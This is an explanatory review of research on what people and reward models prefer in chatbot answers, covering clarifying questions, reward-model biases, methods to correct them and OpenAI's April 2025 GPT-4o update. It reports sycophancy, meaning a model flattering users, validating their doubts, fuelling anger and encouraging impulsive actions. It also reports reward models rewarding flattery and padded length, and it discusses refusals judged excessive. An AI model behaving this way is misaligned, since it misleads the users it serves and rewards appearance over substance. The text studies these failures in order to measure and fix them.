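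Users talking to a model repaired a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and reworded their request in 5%. When a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. The paper may have swapped the 18% and 5% figures, because it later says that repairs are rarer than restarts, which account for 10.7% of sessions. The models also "overresponded", giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

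These labels differ for responses that are too short and responses that are too long. If a user reads a story and asks for a longer one, the request counts as a follow-up, which is a sign of success. If the user says "Just give me the story, nothing else", that counts as a repair. A user who just skims an overlong answer leaves no sign of displeasure. This is probably common, since Kim and colleagues found that dissatisfied users often did nothing about the problem. When users did try something, 72% of the problems remained unsolved.

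### Asking before answering

A model could avoid some misreadings by asking what the user means. In WildChat and Bing Chat, the models asked for or offered clarification in only 2% of their turns, while the users did so in 6% of theirs. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, although Shaikh and colleagues present the gap as a contrast between models and people. The MultiWOZ assistants differed more from the models in how often they asked follow-up questions.

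The researchers also built a test, RIFTS, from WildChat prompts. A small model predicted whether each user would later have to correct or clarify something, and the test checks whether an assistant asks a question when one seems to be needed. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four other models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They correctly answered directly on 96% of the prompts that needed no question, but asked a question on only 2% of the others. The small model ranks a prompt that leads to trouble above one that doesn't only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%, so some of the questions the assistants failed to ask may have been unnecessary.

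Preference data may have taught models not to ask clarifying questions, because an annotator who compares only the next responses may prefer a complete answer to a question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead judged each first response by how the conversation ended. If the model asked a question, a simulated user replied and the model then answered. Training favored whichever first response gave more users the answer they expected, and favored direct answers in a tie. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on short factual questions, with scores out of 100 for how well its answers matched the expected ones.

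| Training | Model turns | Ambiguous questions | Unambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 1 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, trained on examples only | 2 | 26.5 | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Always ask, with ordinary preferences added | 2 | 26.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 |
| Always ask, with preferences based on the outcome | 2 | 31.7 | 42.9 | 36.5 |
| Ask or answer, with preferences based on the outcome | 1.57 | 25.1 | 35.2 | 29.1 |

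Training on outcomes helped, while a reward model built from ordinary single-response preferences made no clear difference. But asking a clarifying question raised the score almost as much when the user's original question was unambiguous. GPT-4 played the user and knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow it down, so part of the gain may come from hints that a real user couldn't give.

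The model that chose when to ask gained 4.3 points for an average of 0.57 extra turns. Always asking gained 11.7 points for one extra turn, which is more per turn, so the model didn't choose well when to ask. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% from choosing at random.

Extra turns don't have to take more of the user's time. In *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 people worked with one of three assistants: an ordinary model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or a model trained to collaborate. The trained model did better on several measures and took 10.4% less time than the ordinary model and 15.6% less than the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. These figures imply that the prompted model took about 6% longer than the ordinary one, so simply telling a model to be proactive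 can waste time.

Users may like being asked clarifying questions even when the answer that follows is wrong. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask such questions first. The researchers made some responses break a constraint the user had stated. People who had been asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the response and accepted more responses unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that the questions had covered. Training a model on satisfaction ratings from such conversations could reward it for asking a question and then ignoring what the user had said.

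## Testing reward models with edited responses and repairing them

Researchers have also measured preferences for style in reward models, whose scores guide a language model's training. The studies of votes estimated such preferences from responses that differed in many ways at once. Reward models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change one feature of a response and see how the score changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this for five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They then compared the scores with people's choices, looked for the cause in the training data and tried to correct the reward models.

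### Five features and two rewrites

The five features are:

- Length: more words without more substance.
- Structure: lists instead of continuous prose.
- Jargon: technical terms where plain words would do, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about healthy blood pressure.
- Sycophancy: praise for the user, or agreement with the way the user framed the question.
- Vagueness: many broad statements instead of a few specific ones.

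GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and rewrote that version to have less of it. The two rewrites form the counterfactual pair, which excludes the original answer.

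This procedure comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, who noticed that a language model asked to change one thing also changes others. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. In one example, the original review had a reward of −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6. A rewrite of that rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also had −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos.

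### What people and reward models chose

Three people compared the two versions in each pair and could call a tie. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness, which required specialist knowledge. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored the same pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset. They report how often the reward models and the human majority chose the version with more of the feature, and how often the two disagreed about a pair.

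| Feature | Chosen by reward models | Chosen by people | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | A little less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the average disagreement, which was 39.4%. Structure has the lowest disagreement mainly because people and reward models both chose the structured version nearly every time. Two raters choosing independently and at random, each with an 89.5% chance of picking the structured version, would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

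With jargon, by contrast, the reward models did no better than chance at predicting when people would accept technical language. They chose the version with jargon slightly less than half the time, and choosing it at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement with people on about 49% of pairs.

For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The automatic judges in the study differed from people more clearly, choosing it about 75% to 85% of the time.

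The way the study scores ties exaggerates some of these gaps. A pair counts towards the human figure only if the majority preferred the version with more of the feature, so a tie counts the same as a preference for the other version. Suppose people prefer the longer version in 34 pairs and the shorter one in 46, and call 20 ties. A reward model that matched every clear preference and split the ties evenly would choose the longer version 44 times, and the study would count 10 disagreements. Reward models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, so they can't avoid this penalty.

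### Whether an edit changes only one feature

Rewriting twice removes only some unwanted changes. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the edit and if they add to the reward separately. The second condition means that correcting a typo, for example, is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one.

The first assumption holds for typo correction, which GPT-4o does in both directions, but not for added information, because a model asked for a longer answer may add facts and a model asked for a shorter one may remove them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates length with a longer answer about exercise that adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol, so the two answers differ in content and jargon as well as length.

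The paper's main example of vagueness has a similar problem, because the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a bulleted list with a label for each point. Reward models chose structured answers about 90% of the time. If many of the vague answers were lists, part of the apparent preference for vagueness was a preference for formatting.

The jargon instructions also specify different audiences, with one version meant to suit technically proficient readers and the other meant to be easy for non-experts to understand. The result shows that crowd workers preferred the answer written for non-experts, which isn't quite the same as disliking unnecessary jargon.

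The appendix repeats the instruction for sycophancy, which asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language, where it should give the instruction for removing structure. This is probably a printing error. If GPT-4o had received the sycophancy instruction, both versions would have kept their lists, and it would be hard to explain why people and reward models chose one of them so consistently.

Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length when they rewrote responses twice than when they compared the average rewards of long and short responses. They suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mostly an artefact of the simpler comparison. The 60.1% in the table is compatible with this, since it is only ten points above the 50% that would show no preference. The gap from human preferences is large because people chose the longer version so rarely.

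### Looking for the cause in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to see whether the reward models could have learned these preferences from them. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to favour both features.

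They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with choices in the edited pairs. For length, the correlation was −0.09 with people's choices and 0.67 with those of a strong reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for the reward model. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify slight patterns in their training data.

The evidence supports this explanation better for structure than for length. In the training sample, length was about as weakly related to which response was preferred as it was to people's choices in the edited pairs, so the reward models had no obvious pattern to amplify. Longer responses could still have won more often among responses of equal quality, if rambling answers lost often enough to hide this in the overall correlation. The reward models could also have acquired the preference for length from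 the language models they were built on. Correlations can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers can test them by changing the training data and retraining the reward model.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran that experiment for bold text and lists. They took up to 71,600 preference pairs and deleted every example that contained the format being tested. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in that format, and labelled the formatted response as preferred. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs per format.

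| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, and 0.70% is at most about 500. A small amount of data can therefore cause a strong formatting preference, but the experiment made this preference unusually easy to learn. Only formatting could explain the labels on the added pairs, and no other example contradicted them. In ordinary data, a formatted response usually differs from the alternative in other ways too, and is sometimes rejected.

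Deleting the formatted examples didn't guarantee a neutral reward model either. The model trained without any bold text still chose the response with bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, although this is only about two standard errors above 50%.

### How a slight preference changes what a model writes

Training favors responses with higher reward, so a preference that barely affects one comparison can have a larger effect on the trained model. Suppose that among a model's possible answers to a prompt, length and reward have a correlation of 0.31. If both are normally distributed, the reward model gives the longer of two random answers the higher score about 60% of the time. A developer who samples two answers and keeps the higher-scoring one will get answers 0.17 standard deviations longer than average. Keeping the best of 64 makes them about 0.72 standard deviations longer. Training on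 the selected answers makes the longer style more common, and another round of selection can then start from the longer answers.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that formatting is especially prone to this because adding a list is easier than improving the content. Llama 3 8B already used bold text and lists often, and training it with their biased reward models made it use them even more.

Length can account for much of what preference training appears to achieve. According to Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvements from the reward models of the time.

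Huang and colleagues observed the same growth in length with later models. They sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the language models on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. The average answer from Llama 3 8B grew by more than a fifth with either of two reward models, from 1,967 characters to over 2,400. Answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B grew by 38% with one reward model and 55% with the other. After training, the models had lower average scores across eight benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and mathematics.

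### Retraining on counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by fine-tuning them on pairs in which only the rejected response had the unwanted feature. To make these pairs, they selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred response unchanged. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding 250 ordinary Chatbot Arena examples for structure and for jargon.

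Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the average hides very different results for the five features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (12.6% to 17.3%) |

The results got worse for the two features that the reward models had not overvalued. In every added example, the losing response has the feature, so the models learn to penalize it whether or not people dislike it. People liked the structured answers, so lowering the reward for structure moved the scores away from people's choices. With only 100 test pairs per feature, changes of three to five points could be partly noise, but overcorrection is expected with this kind of training data.

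A developer should therefore measure what people prefer before choosing which features to penalise. The researchers did this in a second experiment, training on length, jargon and vagueness together but not on the other two features. The share of pairs in which the reward models chose the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for people. The share in which they chose the version with more jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% for people.

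Scores on RewardBench hardly changed when the researchers corrected one feature at a time, and fell by about 0.9% on average with the combined training. This suggests the reward models could still recognise better answers in general, though the researchers call the benchmark a coarse measure of usefulness. They didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether the language model's writing would have improved.

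Correcting some features can also disturb others. OffsetBias is an earlier reward model made by training an existing one, FsfairX, on data designed to remove several biases. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that this training reduced how often the model chose bold text, from 95.5% to 77.5%, but increased how often it chose lists, from 68.5% to 84%. Reber and colleagues tested the same two reward models and found that the correction for length had achieved less than it seemed to. The correction may also have introduced a penalty for complex answers.

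### Subtracting the average reward for length

Two other methods leave the reward model's training alone. Huang and colleagues correct the scores after the reward model has produced them. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they plot the rewards of many responses against their lengths and fit a smooth curve, using a regression that gives nearby points more weight. The corrected difference between responses A and B is

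r(A) − r(B) − [m(length of A) − m(length of B)],

where r is the original reward and m is the height of the curve, roughly the average reward at that length.

Suppose response A has 2,000 characters and a reward of 3.0, while response B has 1,000 characters and a reward of 2.6. If responses of about 2,000 characters average 2.5 and those of about 1,000 average 1.8, the difference in length accounts for 0.7 points. The corrected difference is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so B ranks higher.

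Like style control on the Arena, this method removes any credit that longer responses deserve for their extra content. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that removes only part of the estimated bonus, but a developer still has to decide how much of the bonus is undeserved.

They used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for Llama and Gemma, and measured the results with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, in per cent. The table also includes a penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character.

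| Language model and reward model | Before training | Original reward | Simple penalty | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

The correction raised the win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. The simple penalty achieved most of that gain in three of the four cases, although its strength has to be set for each reward model's scale. The win rate is also adjusted to remove the effect of length, so it favours this kind of correction by design. The benchmark scores are more independent evidence. For Llama with FsfairX, the average over eight benchmarks fell from 62.7 to 60.5 after training on the original reward, but only to 61.9 after training on the corrected reward.

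The method corrected 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on one processor. It also works for features other than length, as long as a program can count them. Correcting for markdown raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 1.86 points, compared with 3.11 for length.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change the reward model's internal calculation instead. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists for verbose answers and for concise ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which verbosity moves the representation. They then remove that component:

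corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The reward model calculates its score from the corrected list. If the list were just (3, 2) and verbosity changed only the first number, the corrected list would be (0, 2).

The researchers tested five reward models for three biases. For length, each reward model had to score a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct answer was either about as long as the incorrect one or nearly three times as long. For overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer and measured how much this lowered accuracy. For sycophancy, a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model got right without the suggestion. Arrows show the effect of the repair.

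| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges, points | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 | 24% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 | 31% |
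| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58% |

Only DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, favoured long answers. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was long, which Fein and colleagues attribute to earlier efforts to remove the preference for length. Part of the drop could come from the rewriting, because a small Llama model expanded the correct answers, and the paper describes checking the originals for correctness but not the expanded versions. The researchers also compared an original answer with a rewrite, the same design that gave misleading results in the test with typos.

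The newer reward models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, their scores rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). The repair, which was derived from the mathematics answers, raised the AllenAI model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Longer answers may deserve higher scores on that benchmark, but the same reward model can seem biased against length in one subject and towards it in another.

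The repair almost eliminated the penalty for hedging, but it also made the newer reward models less likely to favor direct answers they could identify as correct. They had nearly always scored such an answer above a hedged version of it, but after the repair they did so only 55% to 77% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the repair for hedging and fell to 69.3% after the repair for length.

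The method did not work well on sycophancy. On one set of questions, the rate at which the Qwen 8B reward model adopted a wrong suggestion fell from 36.5% to 16.0% after the repair. But when the reward model had been wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it adopted the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model seems to represent agreement with the user in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it also removes useful corrections.

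The researchers found another bias that a single direction couldn't capture. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that were more predictable to Qwen2.5 7B than to other language models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Training with such a reward could move a language model towards another model's style, regardless of what its users prefer.

Fein and colleagues also compared their method with Huang and colleagues' correction by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. On mathematics problems, average accuracy was 62.1% with no correction, 61.2% with Huang and colleagues' correction and 62.8% with Fein and colleagues' method. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The average for the four newer reward models stayed at 69.4%.

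On AlpacaEval prompts, the average length-controlled win rate was 51.1% with Fein and colleagues' method and 49.7% with the earlier one. They attribute the difference to the earlier method's curve, which is fitted across all prompts and so mixes the effect of some prompts calling for longer answers with differences in length between answers to the same prompt. Only the latter matter when a reward model is used to choose among answers to one prompt. The smoothed curve removed most of the overall correlation between length and reward but left or even reversed the correlation within prompts. The earlier method is still easier to apply, because it needs only the scores and not the reward model's internal representations.

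### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Neither retraining nor removing a direction solved sycophancy, which had already caused problems in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The company explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, and said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

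The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. OpenAI said such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes included new ways of using memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates their effects, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

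The standard evaluations before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because, like the new reward signal, it relied on how much people liked the responses at the time.

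## Finding the dimensions in the data: What's In My Human Feedback?

Bharadwaj and colleagues could test and correct five features of reward models because they had chosen those five in advance. Their experiment could not have shown whether readers also cared about a feature that wasn't on the list. The same limit applies to the Arena's style features and to the thirteen factors in the PROFILE study. An alternative is to let a program find the ways in which paired responses differ, and then check which differences predict people's choices.

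### What a long list can find

Li and colleagues used one of the longest lists, with 29 properties. They drew 5,240 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering ten kinds of request plus a group of unsafe ones. GPT-4-Turbo rated most properties from 0 to 3, such as how friendly a response was or whether it used informal expressions. It rated five others only when the query called for them, including whether the response supported an opinion the user had expressed. It also counted minor, moderate and severe errors. Li and colleagues then fitted a regression for each kind of request to estimate how much weight people and each of the 32 models used as judges gave each property.

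People were less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo. With other properties equal, people preferred the response with fewer moderate errors 52% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4-Turbo. Minor errors made little difference to either. People disliked responses that admitted a limit, especially when the request was unsafe. When users had expressed an opinion, people most favoured responses that supported it. When a query contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo gave the most weight to correcting it, whereas people gave this little weight.

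The difference in sensitivity to errors is partly due to consistency. The human votes come from many people who disagree with one another, which pulls every estimate for people towards 50%. GPT-4-Turbo is a single judge, so it would look more sensitive to most properties even if it had the average person's priorities. The finding about admitted limits is more reliable, because disagreement can't turn a neutral property into a disliked one.

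Li and colleagues also tested their estimates by changing what models wrote. They instructed four models to show either the three properties a judge liked most or the three it liked least. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, instructing GPT-4-Turbo to show the favoured properties raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 82%. When two of the researchers judged responses to 80 queries, instructions to show the properties people liked most raised the four models' win rates by at most 4 points, which could be chance. Instructions to show the least-liked properties lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. The estimates for people were therefore a better guide to what a model should avoid than to what it should add.

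Designing the properties and the prompts for rating them was laborious, and Li and colleagues suggested that future work should discover the properties automatically.

### From two responses to a few named differences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this with text embeddings, in this case lists of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model. The researchers embed both responses and subtract one list from the other:

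d = embedding of A − embedding of B

The result contains information about how the responses differ, but no single number in it has a clear meaning. To make it readable, they train a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into another set of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the input from them. It is sparse if most of the features must be zero for any given input:

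- z = the largest values of W × d, with the rest set to zero
- rebuilt d = V × z

Training adjusts the weights W and V until the rebuilt difference is as close as possible to the original. The network has 32 features, and on average only four are nonzero for a pair, so it can rebuild the differences well only if each feature captures a contrast that recurs across many pairs.

Each feature's value is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if response B does. Suppose A answers directly in a bulleted list, while B is a paragraph that ends with a question to the user. A feature for lists might be 1.8, a feature for clarifying questions might be −1.1, and the other 30 would be zero.

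The features have no names at this stage. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. The researchers repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. To check each description, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better, or neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, but drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

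GPT-5 isn't told which response won. This avoids the problem Prolific had in HUMAINE, where explanations written with knowledge of the winner failed when a model rescored them without that information.

The last step is a regression for each feature, with the difference in word count held fixed:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

Movva and colleagues report a feature's effect as the win rate of the response with more of the feature in each pair, minus the win rate of the response with less. A difference of −31 points, for example, means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins about 65.5%.

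### What a dataset can measure

The autoencoder doesn't use data on which response people chose, so its features show which preferences could be measured from a dataset. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, for example, people's choices can't show whether they like formality. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur in a dataset its measurable preferences, and those that predict people's choices its expressed preferences.

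Participants in two of the paper's datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start a conversation about values. The PRISM responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with instructions to express diverse values. Those responses are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or emphasise the environment. PRISM is therefore better suited to studying tone, and a researcher could discover this before paying for any comparisons.

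### Seven datasets and their strongest features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding. The table lists some of the features with larger effects, plus two about tone.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, points | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
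| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
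| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tülu 3 training data | Avoids headings, lists and bold text | −13 | 13% |

The effect sizes aren't directly comparable between datasets. For PRISM, the regression used only the best- and worst-ranked of four responses, and for Reddit, only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Both choices make the effects look larger than they would in ordinary pairs.

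To see how much the features explain, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model they trained on the full text of each dataset. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | 32 features | Share retained |
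|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average is 67%, which is high for about four nonzero numbers per pair. The 93% for the Arena is less impressive than it looks, because the reward model predicts those votes poorly.

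On HH-RLHF, most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since the full embeddings retain only about half of the reward model's advantage. One reason is that the embeddings cover only the responses, not the prompt. Adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the score on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, though it made little difference on average. A method that ignores the prompt can find that people like short answers in general, but not that they like them for one kind of question and dislike them for another. *RMGAP* and the surveys of misread intent suggest that preferences that depend on the prompt are common.

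Other researchers have looked for structure in the requests. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides preference pairs among 20 small reward models and describes in words what each one handles, such as requests for advice on a personal or professional challenge. Together, the small models were about as accurate as a single reward model (83.8% against 83.5%).

### Where the datasets disagree

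Each dataset has its own features, so the table can't show whether people in two datasets react differently to the same thing. For a direct comparison, GPT-5 mini judged 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets on the same 12 features.

Direct answers and structured formatting were preferred in nearly every dataset, but the effect of informality varied. An informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations or emoji was strongly preferred in Arena votes, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 features. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and the Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasises harm was favoured on Reddit but disfavoured in Community Alignment.

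These results qualify Cheng and colleagues' finding that preferred responses sounded slightly less human-like, including on the Arena and Reddit. Their measure, HumT, covers only a response's opening, whereas Movva and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check the whole response for jokes, exclamations and emoji. Movva and colleagues also held length fixed and used newer Arena votes.

The disagreements between Arena and PRISM may come from the subjects people discussed rather than from different tastes. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to offend. The same person might enjoy slang in a Reddit thread about films and dislike it in an answer about abortion. Either way, if a developer combines PRISM and Arena data in one training set, the informal response will win in some pairs and lose in others. The reward model will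 learn when to favor informality only if it can distinguish the two settings from the prompt.

### Relabelling the Arena's votes against refusals

The strongest feature in the Arena data is the one for refusing a request. In the pairs where it was largest, Movva and colleagues found that one model had typically refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the response that complied. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding, in older Arena data, that voters disliked responses that admitted limits.

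To keep a reward model from learning this, the researchers took the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and swapped the labels so that the refusal won. They trained one small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the original votes and another on the altered votes, then tested both on RewardBench 2.

The reward model trained on the original votes picked the right response on the safety questions 8.9% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels swapped, its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

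This is a large effect for a small change in the data. Swapping the labels changed what the reward model learned, which is evidence that the feature captures something real. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers didn't use it to train a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot's behaviour would change.

Swapping labels also replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers'. Most of the published examples are sexual or otherwise clearly objectionable. But in one, a user asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten her companions, and one model wrote it while the other refused. Some readers would call the request dark comedy and the refusal excessive, but the altered data would teach a reward model that the refusal was better.

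Swapping the labels on the same 1,000 votes also changes the leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena's ratings this way, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Style control wouldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't adjust for refusals.

### Personalising only the layout

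An average preference can hide people who prefer the opposite. The Community Alignment dataset records which annotator made each choice, so the researchers could estimate a separate weight for each person and see how much the weights varied.

Annotators differed most in whether they preferred prose or lists. The average annotator clearly preferred lists, with a weight of −0.37 for prose, but the standard deviation of the weights across annotators was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. By the model's estimate, 18% of annotators prefer prose.

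Movva and colleagues then adjusted the weight of this one feature for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1%, a small gain that they tested on only one dataset. The advantage of adjusting a single feature is that a developer can let a chatbot learn which users like paragraphs without also letting it learn which political views they want to hear. Personalisation with an ordinary reward model would mix the two.

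### How far the descriptions can be trusted

Describing each feature in a sentence is the weakest part of the method. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset had a description that passed the fidelity test, compared with 4.9 with principal component analysis instead of the autoencoder. But the test is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18, which means it accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33. Even a perfect description couldn't reach 1, because the marks have only three values while the features vary continuously.

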